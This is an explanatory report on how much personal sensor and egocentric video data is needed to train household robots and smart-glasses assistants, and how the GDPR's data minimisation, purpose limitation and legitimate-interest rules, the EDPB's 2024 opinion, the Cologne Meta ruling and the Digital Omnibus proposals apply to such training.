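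Egocentric video is much cheaper. Someone wears a camera while cooking or repairing a phone, and software estimates where their hands are in each frame. The model learns to predict the hand movements and, in many systems, the next images. A shorter round of training on robot recordings then adapts it to a particular machine. When Ma, Bi and colleagues compared 5,000 hours of human video with 5,000 hours of robot data, the model that started from human video had a 90% higher success rate under unfamiliar conditions. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of human video, because robots in such datasets mostly repeat scripted tasks at fixed workstations.

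Other teams have measured how much additional video helps. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours from 9,869 scenes. Dyna Robotics (2026), whose robots work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, trained its Dyna-2 model on more than a million hours, about 170 years of waking life. It hopes to reach ten million. *ZEGO* (2026), a paper on gathering such footage from the web, reports Dyna-2's average results. Two papers from November, *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) and *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), also varied the amount of human video.

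| Source | Human video | What improved on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *ZEGO*, on Dyna-2 | 1,000 to 1 million hours | Average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53% |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0 to 7,831 hours | Success on four tasks rose at each of four steps |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | 0 to 50,000 hours | Success with a different tablecloth and lighting rose from 2.5% to 67.5% |
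| Ma, Li and colleagues | 45,900 hours added to 14,600 hours of robot data | Success on 20 tasks without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5% |

These gains are large, and none of the curves has clearly flattened. But each further gain takes far more video than the one before. Zheng and colleagues fit the model's error in predicting human hand movements with the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D,

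where D is the amount of video. (The paper gives D in hours, but it must mean thousands of hours, since the error would otherwise be negative.) Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The first doubling takes another 1,000 hours, while the one from 10,000 to 20,000 takes another 10,000. The formula also can't hold forever, because it would reach an error of zero at about three million hours.

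Dyna-2 shows the same pattern. Its average score was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue. Each additional 1,000 hours added about 0.9 percentage points between the first two sizes, but only about 0.009 between the last two.

Developers can cut hours of recording more easily than variety. Ma, Li and colleagues found that performance rose faster when the number of tasks and scenes grew along with the hours than when only the hours grew. A developer could therefore drop many repeated recordings of the same kitchen with little loss of performance, but would still need recordings from many different kitchens. That's awkward for privacy, because it means recording many households.

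### Finding out which details matter

To minimise data, a company that wants to train robots on hand movements might store only the position of each wrist and not of every finger. When Zheng and colleagues trained models only on wrist movements, the robots performed poorly at all the tasks, particularly using tongs and separating playing cards, because they gripped too weakly or closed the hand too early. It took an experiment to show that the finger data was necessary.

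Other details are of little use. Ma, Li and colleagues describe the movement of both hands with 16 numbers at each moment: three for each hand's position, four for its orientation and one for how far it is open. They left out movements of the head and body, which were mostly irrelevant to the task. They also cut the footage from 104,289 hours to 50,000 by discarding parts in which the hands were out of view, the estimated movements jumped, or little was happening.

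Developers thus already discard a lot of data to improve quality, but they collect the discarded half first. The footage they keep also shows much more than hands. *HumanNet* (2026), which presents a million hours of human video and supplied most of the footage for *Open-HumanWAM*, acknowledges that first-person recordings may capture bystanders, private documents, screens and sensitive interiors.

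### Rare events and long memories

Suppose a developer needs 1,000 real falls to train a wearable detector, and wearers fall twice a year on average. The developer would have to monitor them for 500 person-years, which is about 2.6 million hours if each person wears the device for 14 hours a day.

The developer doesn't have to keep all of that. If the existing detector raises one false alarm a week and recognises both falls, 500 person-years produce 27,000 alarms. Saving ten seconds of readings around each gives 75 hours of data. Rare events are therefore a much stronger reason to monitor for a long time than to store everything.

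However, an existing detector can only select falls it already recognises. If it misses people who slide slowly off a chair, those falls never enter the training set, and the next version will probably miss them too. The developer could ask a smaller group of volunteers for permission to keep their complete readings for a few months, or it could save a random sample of quiet periods.

Personal memory is a different issue because the useful data all come from one person. An assistant needs several weeks of history to notice that its user always forgets the bins on Tuesdays, and more than a year to say when the boiler was last due for a service. But a model doesn't have to be trained on this history. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of technical methods, describes assistants that look up personal information only when a question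 calls for it. The glasses or phone could store "boiler serviced on 3 March", delete the video, and send that one line to the server a year later. The assistant could then use a longer history to give a better answer without giving the company a longer recording. According to the review, choosing the smallest sufficient extract is still an open problem, and none of the methods it covers guarantees that nothing else leaks.

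### What a developer can leave out, and when

Staab and colleagues sort methods by what they remove, by who removes it and by whether this happens before or after the data leave the person's device. Applied to home robots, the main options look roughly like this:

| Reduction | Example | Where it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer records | Stop after a set number of clips, or drop near-duplicates | Before collection if the developer requests data in batches; on its server if it selects from an archive |
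| Fewer features | No sound, no faces | On the robot, once the developer knows what it needs |
| Coarser values | Distances to the nearest five centimetres | On the robot or on the server |
| Altered values | Random noise added to movements | On the robot or on the server |
| Encoded data | Numbers summarising an image in place of the image | Usually on the server, after collection |

The reductions differ in whom they protect and how much. Dropping half of the households protects that half completely but does nothing for the others, while removing the sound from every recording protects everyone a little.

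Many of the methods have a practical flaw as a way of limiting collection, because they need all the features or records to find out which ones a model can do without. A developer can get around this by testing a small group first. It might collect complete recordings from 500 paid volunteers, determine that the model needs hands and objects but no faces or speech, and have customers' robots remove everything else before uploading anything. The same approach works when the finished model is in use. It matters even more then, because a product may have millions of users but only a few thousand people in its training data.

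### A smaller dataset can be just as revealing

For *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues, 2024), researchers turned the legal principle into an optimisation problem. Imagine the training data as a table with one row per person and one column per feature. A second table of the same size, B, contains a 1 for each entry the developer keeps and marks the others as removed. The task is to

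minimise the number of 1s in B, subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α.

Here θ is the model trained on all the data, θ_B is the model trained only on the entries kept, J is a model's average error on the full dataset, and α is the loss of quality the developer will tolerate. Each candidate for B requires training a new model, so the problem has two levels. With 10,000 people and 20 features there are 2^200,000 possible choices of B, so the team used methods that find good solutions without trying every one.

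With data from a bank's telemarketing campaign, keeping 18.75% of the entries lowered accuracy by only 2%, and keeping 6.25% lowered it by 5%. Ganesh and colleagues also ran one method five times, removing three quarters of the entries each time. The sets of entries kept by any two runs overlapped by at most 25.51%. This is awkward for regulators, because there may be no single set of "necessary" data, only many different sets that work about equally well.

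The developer's choice of set therefore matters. The team simulated an attacker who has a person's original record and tries to find the matching one in the reduced dataset. The score is 1 if the correct record comes first in the attacker's ranking, one half if it comes second, and so on, averaged over everyone. For a dataset of handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 under most methods even when only about 20% of the data remained. A few pixels were enough to tell one image from all the others, much as a few body measurements can largely distinguish one headset user from another.

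The attacker in this test held the complete original data, which few real attackers do, but for motion data a second recording of the same person can serve the same purpose. The risk fell in step with the size of the dataset when the team removed whole records at random, but not when it removed the least useful features, because the remaining features could still be unique to a person. When the team adjusted its methods to favour removing features with many different values, the risk for the digits fell by more than half with the same loss of accuracy. The amount of data a company deletes is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects privacy.

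*Only What's Necessary* (Aslam, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with software that flags unusual events in video from fixed cameras. The researchers reduced the footage in several ways and trained a detector on each version. They then applied the same reductions to 515 other videos and trained a second model to predict private attributes such as gender, skin tone and whether a face was visible.

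| Footage | Detection, walkway videos | Detection, avenue videos | Private attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.5% | 83.0% | 70.2% |
| Every fifth frame | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.0% |
| People blurred | 81.3% | 75.6% | 62.4% |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 84.3% | 73.9% | 61.4% |
| People masked out | 70.0% | 68.4% | 59.1% |
| Background removed | 58.3% | 50.6% | 68.2% |

The detection figures measure how reliably the software ranks unusual moments above normal ones, and guessing would score 50%. The last column is the average precision of the model that predicts private attributes, so lower is better.

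Skipping four frames out of five removes most of the footage but almost none of the private information, because one clear frame is enough to reveal a face. Blurring protects people better, even though it keeps every frame. Removing the background is worse than blurring on every measure in the table. A company that removed the background could hardly call its design necessary, because blurring works better and intrudes less.

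Aslam and colleagues consider every fifth frame with blurring the best compromise, but that depends on how one weighs detection against privacy. On the avenue videos, this setting lowers detection by nine percentage points, which might be acceptable for spotting a cyclist on a footpath but not for noticing that someone has collapsed. The results for private attributes also come from different videos than the detection results, and the cameras don't move. A robot that drives around a flat could produce different figures.

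### When to stop collecting

Both experiments start from existing datasets. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule for when a company that is still collecting data should stop. The company collects a small batch, trains its model on samples of different sizes and plots error against the amount of data. It then uses the curve to estimate how much the next batch would help, and stops when the expected benefit falls below a threshold.

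Such curves typically have three parts. With very little data, the model is poor. Then it improves steadily, and eventually more data hardly help. Fitting one smooth curve to all the data tends to exaggerate the value of collecting more, because it extends the steady improvement into the flat part. The team therefore fits a separate curve to each part. In one test with Google ratings of businesses, the right stopping point, calculated with hindsight, was 42% of the available ratings. The new method stopped at 41%, and a common single-curve method stopped at 62%.

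An invented example shows what the rule can and can't do. Suppose an assistant recognises household objects, and its error rate after training on n labelled images is

error = 0.05 + 2/√n.

With 10,000 images, it gets 7% wrong. The number of images it needs depends on the purpose the company has written down:

| Stated purpose | Images needed |
|---|---|
| An error of 6% | 40,000 |
| An error of 5.5% | 160,000 |
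| An error of 5.1% | 4,000,000 |
| The lowest possible error | No limit |

The ten-millionth image is still "necessary" under the last wording, because it lowers the error slightly. So the more broadly a company words its purpose, the less data minimisation limits its learning system.

A stopping rule doesn't remove this freedom, because someone has to choose the threshold. If the company stops when another 10,000 images would lower the error by less than 0.1 percentage points, it stops at about 42,000. With a threshold of 0.01 points, it continues to about 210,000. With the Google ratings, cutting the threshold to one fifth moved the ideal stopping point from 22% of the data to 75% under one method of choosing which ratings to request.

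An authority should therefore ask why the company needs a particular error rate. A 6% error rate may be good enough for an assistant that suggests where to put a vase, but even 5.1% would be alarming for one that reads medicine labels to a blind person. In that case, the company might need a different model as well as more data. Shanmugam and colleagues also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a model that needs a lot of personal data. The authority would then have to ask whether another model could reach the same error rate with less personal data.

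The rule works least well when a skill appears suddenly. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, Dyna-2 succeeded 0% of the time with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of video, and 90% of the time with a million, according to topicqueue. Applied to this task alone, the rule would have ended collection at 10,000 hours. Dyna tested only these four sizes, so perhaps 200,000 hours would have been enough. But a developer at 100,000 hours couldn't have known that a million would work, and would have found it hard to argue to an authority that another 900,000 hours were necessary.

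### Is the GDPR incompatible with machine learning?

Tal Zarsky, a law professor, argued in 2017 that the GDPR is incompatible with big data, the analysis of very large datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Such analysis benefits from keeping data and combining them for new purposes, while purpose limitation and data minimisation require companies to decide early what the data are for and collect only what that purpose needs. Michèle Finck, a legal scholar, and Asia Biega, a computer scientist, who both also worked on the stopping rule, were more hopeful in 2021. They argued that many systems could work with much less data, and that the two principles are workable if researchers and regulators translate them into technical practice.

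The experiments on narrow tasks support Finck and Biega. A model that predicts who will accept a bank's offer needed less than a fifth of its data, and a recommender system could stop collecting data before it had half. Each task has one measurable goal that stays the same throughout training. Glasses functions that recognise a wake phrase or read bus numbers are similar.

The robot studies fit Zarsky's argument better. The developers want robots that can do household tasks nobody has listed yet, and performance was still improving at a million hours of data. It's difficult to say in advance which of those hours a future task will need.

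But that doesn't make large-scale robot training illegal under data minimisation. The principle sets no maximum, and a developer with good measurements might show that it needs a million hours of footage for a clearly stated set of skills. The conflict seems sharper with purpose limitation. *HumanNet* acknowledges that its third-person footage may show homes, workplaces and social interactions that people did not originally record for machine learning. A million hours of footage recorded for robot training would avoid that problem, even though it is just as much data. So Zarsky's claim is more convincing about reuse than about the amount of data.

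A further concern is that collecting less will make systems worse for minorities. Suppose the object-recognition assistant also has to follow the gestures of people with a hand tremor, who make up 1% of users, and that the error curve above applies to each group separately. A random sample of 40,000 recordings contains 400 from people with a tremor. The error is 6% for the majority and 15% for them. To bring their error down to 6% by random collection, the company would need four million recordings in total. If it specifically recruits people with a tremor, it needs 40,000 from each group, or 80,000. (In practice the groups would learn something from each other's data, so the real gap would be smaller.)

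Data minimisation doesn't rule out the second plan. Shanmugam and colleagues point out that data must also be adequate, which can require collecting more about underrepresented groups. But the company would be asking a small group for far more data than it asks of everyone else, and that data would be about their health. The researchers found the same imbalance in automated methods that request whichever data seem most informative. These methods took a large share of the data from a few users.

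Careless minimisation can harm underrepresented people whether it removes their data or keeps it. Staab and colleagues note that removing rare values to protect privacy may also remove these people from the data and make the model less fair to them. Ganesh and colleagues warn that a method that looks for redundant data will mostly discard data about people who resemble the majority, leaving everyone else exposed. A company should therefore check error rates and privacy risks for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to each one.

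For roughly 20% of the users in the rating experiments, recommendations got worse as the system collected more data, so the claim that collection "improves your experience" was false for them.

### Synthetic data, paid participants and federated learning

A developer can also affect fewer people's privacy by using computer simulations to produce robot movements in which no person appears. In the training data of *OpenWAM* (2026), an open system for controlling robots, 7,434 of about 14,640 hours are synthetic. But simulators are unreliable in some household situations that matter. topicqueue describes a test of three physics engines, none of which matched real measurements across all 14 types of task. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving fabric and soft objects, so a robot trained in simulation may fold laundry badly even if it stacks boxes well.

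Other synthetic data come from a generative model trained on real recordings. Staab and colleagues point out that the developer still has to collect those recordings, and that the model may memorise some of them and reproduce parts. Memorisation is more likely when the original dataset is small.

Paying people to record themselves solves more of the problem. At €20 an hour, a million hours would cost €20 million, a lot for a start-up but not for a company that sells glasses around the world. Many participants could also film work they are doing anyway. For one factory dataset, 14,228 workers wearing cameras recorded 100,405 hours, or about seven hours each, according to the dataset survey by Ma, Bi and colleagues. Dyna's million hours came from its own operations and from data partners, so a company doesn't have to take such footage from its customers' homes.

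These participants know why they are recording, but the people around them may not. For *HubEgo-100K* (2026), contributors filmed themselves doing skilled work and agreed that the recordings could be used to train AI and robots. Under the dataset's documentation, other people may be present, and their protection depends on privacy measures. The robots in *AIRoA MoMa* (2026) also recorded bystanders, and the team blurred 8.6% of the videos before publication.

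*HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work next to people, is an example of a more careful project. Participants signed consent forms and knew which data the five cameras would record. The team collected no sound and blurred faces in the public version, although the consent form allowed it to show them. However, the participants were employees who took part during working hours, and employees can't always refuse freely. Anyone may also copy and redistribute the dataset, so a participant who later changes their mind can't count on every copy being deleted.

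Paid participants may also be less varied than customers. In Zheng and colleagues' data, homes account for only 9.5% of the hours and retail for 20.1%. A model trained mostly on footage from shops and workshops may need more footage of dim, cluttered flats with small children, which people are least willing to share.

In federated learning, the recordings stay on people's devices. The company sends its current model to each device, which trains it on local data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. The company combines the changes from many devices and repeats the process.

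This reduces what the company receives, but not what the device records. Staab and colleagues explain that a company can sometimes reconstruct complete training examples from the changes it receives. To prevent this, developers combine the method with encryption that reveals only the sum of many people's changes, and with the calibrated noise of differential privacy. A model trained with this noise needs more data to reach the same accuracy, so protecting each person better can mean recording more people.

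Model size is another obstacle to federated learning. The video model behind *OpenWAM* has five billion parameters. At two bytes each, one full set of updates takes up 10 gigabytes, and training needs many rounds. Compression would help, but glasses with a small battery and most phones still won't train such a model. Federated learning suits small models much better, such as those that detect a wake phrase or predict the next word someone will type.

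## When may sensor recordings be used to train AI models?

A company that sells AI glasses can pay people to record training footage, but it also receives images whenever customers ask its assistant about something in view. If it collects an image to answer a question and later decides to train on it, it has to pass the compatibility test. If it names training as a purpose from the start, it avoids that test but needs a legal basis for training that covers everyone in the picture.

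### From an answer to a training set

Suppose a wearer asks their device to translate a menu. The image it captures also shows a couple at the next table and a box of pills beside one of their plates. The provider wants to use the image to train the model that interprets pictures.

Training is more closely linked to answering a user's question than advertising is to rendering, because training may help the assistant translate the next menu better. The link is still weaker than in *Digi*, where the new use was correcting errors, and it is weaker again if the image helps train a general model that will also generate videos or steer robots.

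The context differs between the wearer and the couple. The wearer has an account and may have seen a setup screen that mentioned training, while the couple have no relationship with the provider and do not know that the image exists. The menu is harmless data, but the pills are sensitive. If the image is used for training, a contractor could look at the couple, and it would be difficult to remove them from the model afterwards.

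Safeguards could change the result. If the provider kept only the menu text and a corrected translation, without the account name, hardly any personal data would remain, and the reuse would probably pass the compatibility test. Using the whole image to train a general model would probably fail, mainly because of the couple. Even for the wearer's own data, the provider would need consent if the EDPB is right that the compatibility test does not cover data read from a user's device.

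### Legitimate interest in three steps

A company that wants to keep bystanders in its footage has to rely on legitimate interest, since it normally cannot get their consent. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, European authorities jointly accept that legitimate interest can justify training, provided the company passes a three-step test.

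The company first has to identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and not speculative. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* gives two of the EDPB's examples, a conversational agent that assists users and AI that improves cybersecurity. A better assistant for blind wearers would presumably also qualify.

The company then has to show that training on these personal data is necessary for that interest. Data minimisation matters here because the EDPB wants authorities to consider how much personal data the company uses and whether it could achieve the same with less. A glasses company would have to explain why it can't use paid participants, or cover the faces in its customers' images. It might reply that paid participants rarely film dim, cluttered flats. That is a fair reason to use customers' images of their flats, but it doesn't justify keeping strangers' faces in them.

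In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the rights of the people in the data. The result depends largely on what those people can reasonably expect. The EDPB's criteria for judging this include whether the data were public, where they came from, whether the person has any relationship with the company, and whether the person knows the data are online. A company can improve its position with measures the law does not require, such as waiting between collecting data and training on them so that people have time to react, or letting anyone opt out without giving reasons.

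Such measures serve the wearer fairly well but do little for the couple in the restaurant, who cannot react to something they have not noticed.

The EDPB also left several questions out of the Opinion. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists special-category data, the compatibility of purposes and data protection by design among them. A company that wants to train on customers' camera images has to answer all of these questions, but the EDPB only reminds companies that they matter.

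### When a trained model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to a model that contains no personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, it is very unlikely that someone could extract their data directly from the model or that a query could return their data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. A model built to provide information about people in its training data, such as one that names them from images of their faces, is not anonymous under this test. The EDPB rejects the argument, made by some developers, that models never contain personal data because they consist of numbers rather than pictures or sentences.

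Whether sensor recordings may be used for training depends on the model. An attacker can learn little about the recordings from a robot model that outputs only gripper movements. But some models trained on first-person video also predict the next images, and these could in principle reproduce a face or a living room. The risk is probably higher for a home than for a passer-by, because a wearer's kitchen appears in thousands of similar frames, and models tend to memorise what is repeated in their training data.

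It is also hard to prove by testing that a model is very unlikely to reveal a recognisable person from its training data. Suppose testers send it 10,000 queries and this never happens. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 leaks a day if customers send ten million similar queries daily. The EDPB therefore also considers the design, including what the developer removed before training. A developer that covers faces at that stage has much less to prove. The EDPB also expects tests with known attacks, such as membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular recording was in the training set.

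### When the training was unlawful

The consequences of unlawful training depend on whether personal data remain in the model and on who uses it:

- If the same company trains and uses the model, and the model still contains personal data, the authority has to decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have checked beforehand where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. A small robot maker that licenses a model can't inspect a million hours of footage, but it can ask these questions.
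- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of its later use. New data that users feed into it are still subject to the GDPR.

In the last of these cases, the training itself remains a breach despite the anonymising afterwards, and authorities can still act on it. Their powers include fines, temporary limits on processing and the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman. If a smaller step is not enough, the EDPB says an authority may order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. Deleting a model that took months to train would cost the developer far more than most fines.

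### Public posts and passers-by

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on posts that adult users of Facebook and Instagram had made public. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had applied for an urgent injunction. Hamburg's data protection authority had considered urgent measures against the same training and dropped them after the judgment.

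The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive means would work equally well, since the training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not completely anonymise. In weighing the interests, it relied on the fact that the posts were public and search engines could find them. It also relied on the fact that Meta had announced its plans and informed users in its apps, and that users could object or make their posts private. The training data did not include direct identifiers such as names or email addresses, which the court also took into account.

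Hamburg's authority argues that people filmed by glasses are in a different position. They usually don't notice the recording, so they can't give informed consent, and in the authority's view Meta usually has no other legal basis for training on their data. Each of the facts that helped Meta in Cologne looks weaker for them:

| What counted in Meta's favour | Public posts | Strangers in glasses footage |
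|---|---|---|
| The data were already public | Yes | No, unless the wearer publishes the recording |
| People had been informed | Users, in the app | Usually not |
| People could prevent the use | By objecting or changing a setting | Hardly |
| No direct identifiers | Names and addresses left out | A face or voice can identify someone without a name |
| No milder means | Accepted for this training | Doubtful, since companies can pay participants and cover faces |

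The Cologne court was concerned with data that anyone could already look up. Scenes on a public street are different, because a few dozen people may see someone crossing a square, but none of them can search for the scene a year later. The EDPB's criteria also require the data themselves to be public, so it is not enough that a recording was made in a public place.

A better objection is that the Cologne case also involved third parties. Users post pictures of friends, children and strangers, some of whom have no account, never received Meta's notice and could not change anyone's settings. The court allowed the training despite knowing this. For sensitive data about such people, it drew on the CJEU's case law on search engines and held that Article 9's prohibition takes effect only once the person asks for removal.

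The distinction is less clear than Hamburg's argument suggests, because a stranger in the background of a public holiday photo is in much the same position whether a phone or a pair of glasses took it. The distinction does hold for the unpublished recordings that most glasses users send to an assistant. Bystanders in those recordings are in a different position from users on every point in the table, and a rule that removes data only on request does not protect them.

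The Cologne judgment also has limited weight because it was made in urgent proceedings after a summary examination and does not bind courts elsewhere. The CJEU has not ruled on AI training with either kind of data.

### Objecting to a recording nobody noticed

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. The GDPR requires it to stop unconditionally only when the processing is for direct marketing.

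Bystanders can object only if they know they may have been recorded. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, cites a study by HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, points out that people would also have to walk up to the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. Even if the wearer deleted it, any copy that the assistant had already sent to a server would remain.

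If the bystander does find out and writes to the company, it would have to find them among millions of unnamed images. Under Article 11, a company that can show it is unable to identify someone does not have to grant access or erasure unless the person supplies more information, and it need not collect extra data just to identify them. Article 11 does not suspend the right to object, but the company would still have to find the person's images. A date, a place and a photo of the bystander's jacket might help if the company has kept the time and location of each image, but data minimisation would often require it to delete those details.

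A register of people who do not want to be in training data would have a similar flaw. To apply it, the company would have to compute a face template for everyone in every image and compare it with the templates of those who had objected. It would therefore process biometric data on all passers-by to exclude a few. Covering every face before the image leaves the phone protects more people and does not require a register.

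It makes more sense to keep training off unless the wearer turns it on. This reduces the number of images used for training, but the wearer still cannot consent for other people in them, such as a couple at the next table.

### Getting data back out of a model

People can demand erasure under Article 17 if, for example, they have successfully objected to the processing of their data or the company had no legal basis for it. Deleting an image from a training set is simple once the company has found it, but the image's effect on a finished model is spread over billions of parameters.

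The only sure way to remove the effect is to train the model again without the image. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make this cheaper. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If it splits the data into 20 parts and one person asks for erasure, it only has to retrain one model, or 5% of the total. But if 100 people ask and their data are spread at random, with each person in one part, the requests affect on average

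20 × (1 − 0.95^100) ≈ 19.9 parts,

so the developer has to retrain practically everything. Models trained on small parts also tend to be worse than one trained on all the data. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves roughly as though it had never seen the recording, but it is difficult to verify that nothing remains.

Companies therefore often prefer to filter the model's output so that it does not reveal memorised data. This protects people's data from other users, but it is not erasure, because the data remain in the model, and a filter can fail.

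A person may not even be able to prove that a company used the recording. Theresia Crone, an activist and law student, told Soares that tech companies are often "black boxes". The GDPR requires the company to demonstrate compliance, which helps once an authority investigates, but somebody has to give the authority a reason to investigate. If rights are this hard to use after training, protection for bystanders depends mainly on which recordings the company decides to take and what it removes from them before training.

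### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments*, a software vendor's guide, makes a practical case for this. It argues that nobody can collect consent from everyone in a very large dataset, that developers have no contract with most of these people, and that developers have not known whether legitimate interest would be enough.

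The member states' governments, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed course several times. In April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported that they explicitly opposed Article 88c. According to *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026), wording on legitimate interest returned in a draft of 21 May. In comments due on 2 June, Denmark still complained that without Article 88c it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026). On 21 October, the governments agreed on a mandate (ST-14756-2026) that replaced the Commission's version with a new Article 88bis.

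| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for AI training | Legitimate interest | Legitimate interest |
| Right to object | Unconditional | Article 21, so the company can sometimes continue |
| Safeguards | Names data minimisation, transparency and protection of data left in the model | Refers to existing duties |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Allowed if the company tries to avoid them and removes those it finds | Only if incidental and residual |
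| Definition of personal data | Depends on what the holder can identify | Unchanged, with a new article on pseudonymised data |

The change to the right to object does little for bystanders who don't know about the recording, because they cannot use either version of the right. An unconditional right would help Instagram users, who know about the training and could stop it without giving reasons.

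The rule on sensitive data matters more to companies that record outdoors, because their footage will always contain some. Cornelißen explains that, under the Council's text, a company may not deliberately collect such data for training and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an earlier draft, from May, went further and excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. This would arguably have ruled out an image that a wearer sends with a question.

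Suppose a company has a million clips, 2% of which (20,000) show something sensitive, and its filter finds 95% of those. The company deletes the 19,000 it finds, and the 1,000 it misses stay in the training data. The exception is meant for missed clips like these. But a duty to delete what is found also gives companies a reason to search less thoroughly. Authorities would have to require a reasonably effective filter and evidence of how much it misses.

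The new article on pseudonymised data could have a larger effect on motion and gaze recordings. In Cornelißen's account, data without names would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people. The GDPR applies again if that recipient passes the data to someone who can, and it always applies to a processor working on a company's behalf. This largely follows the CJEU's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. Purpose limitation and data minimisation would not apply to a robotics laboratory that buys coded recordings and cannot identify anyone, and it could keep the recordings indefinitely. The GDPR would still apply to a laboratory that could match them to other recordings of the same people.

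*Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, warns that organisations would constantly have to track for whom a dataset counts as personal data. This is a particular problem for motion data, whose status as personal data can change over time.

### Data minimisation and Article 5 in the two versions

The Commission's Article 88c names data minimisation as a safeguard for when a developer selects its sources and when it trains and tests the model. The Council appears to have dropped this. *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), by ETUCE, the European federation of education unions, criticised a leaked September draft for removing the protections on data minimisation, transparency and children. noyb's *AI* (2026) says the adopted text contains only two references, to the right to object in Article 21 and the general duty of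 compliance in Article 24, and argues that both would apply anyway.

Data minimisation applies in any case, because Article 5(1)(c) covers all processing of personal data. The Commission did not propose to change that provision, and none of these accounts of the Council's mandate reports a change to it. Legitimate interest also requires that the processing be necessary. The deletion would remove the reference to selecting sources, the stage at which a glasses company decides whether to use recordings from paid participants or from its customers' living rooms. A company could argue in court that the legislator removed the words deliberately, but that argument is weak while Article 5 stands.

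The Commission wants to amend the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) so that its exception for scientific research applies regardless of the factors in Article 6(4). It also wants to define research broadly enough to include work with a commercial aim. An April 2026 note from the Council of the EU contains an amendment to Article 5(1)(b) too, but restores the reference to Article 6(4). In its February draft recitals, the Council of the EU (2026) included research in "academic, industry and other settings".

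If this amendment became law, a glasses maker could describe developing a new vision model as research and skip the compatibility test for its archive of menu pictures. Authorities might not accept that routine product improvement is research, and Article 89 requires research to respect data minimisation. The amendment could still affect purpose limitation more than Article 88bis, which concerns the legal basis and does not by itself make a new use compatible with the old one.

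Under either version of the AI article, wearers would still be protected by the rule that requires consent for reading data from devices. The Council wants to keep this rule in the ePrivacy Directive, with exceptions for purposes such as security and audience measurement. Cornelißen's list of exceptions does not include AI training.

### The dispute over Article 88bis

Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister of state for European affairs, defended the Council's position by saying the measures will "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals, White reports. According to White, the member states describe the changes on AI training as clarifications of the lawful ground for processing, together with appropriate safeguards.

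According to noyb, they amount to a "digital expropriation". It reads the text as automatically assuming that a company's interest in AI prevails, even over the interests of people who have never been its customers and even when the data are decades old. It also expects large US companies to benefit most, because few European companies hold comparable amounts of data.

On Cornelißen's milder reading, companies must still weigh their interest against people's rights, because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which requires this. If that is right, the arguments in the restaurant couple's case would be much the same as today, though a company could more easily show that its interest is legitimate. noyb's claim that the text adds no new protection is stronger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above the GDPR, also requires that personal data be processed for specified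 purposes, so the CJEU could interpret Article 88bis narrowly whatever the governments intended.

The data protection authorities took a position between the two camps in the EDPB and EDPS's joint opinion of 11 February 2026. According to Agence Europe, they favoured Article 88c if the legislator added safeguards. They opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept". The governments also rejected that definition. They kept the permission for AI but, according to noyb, added no substantial safeguards.

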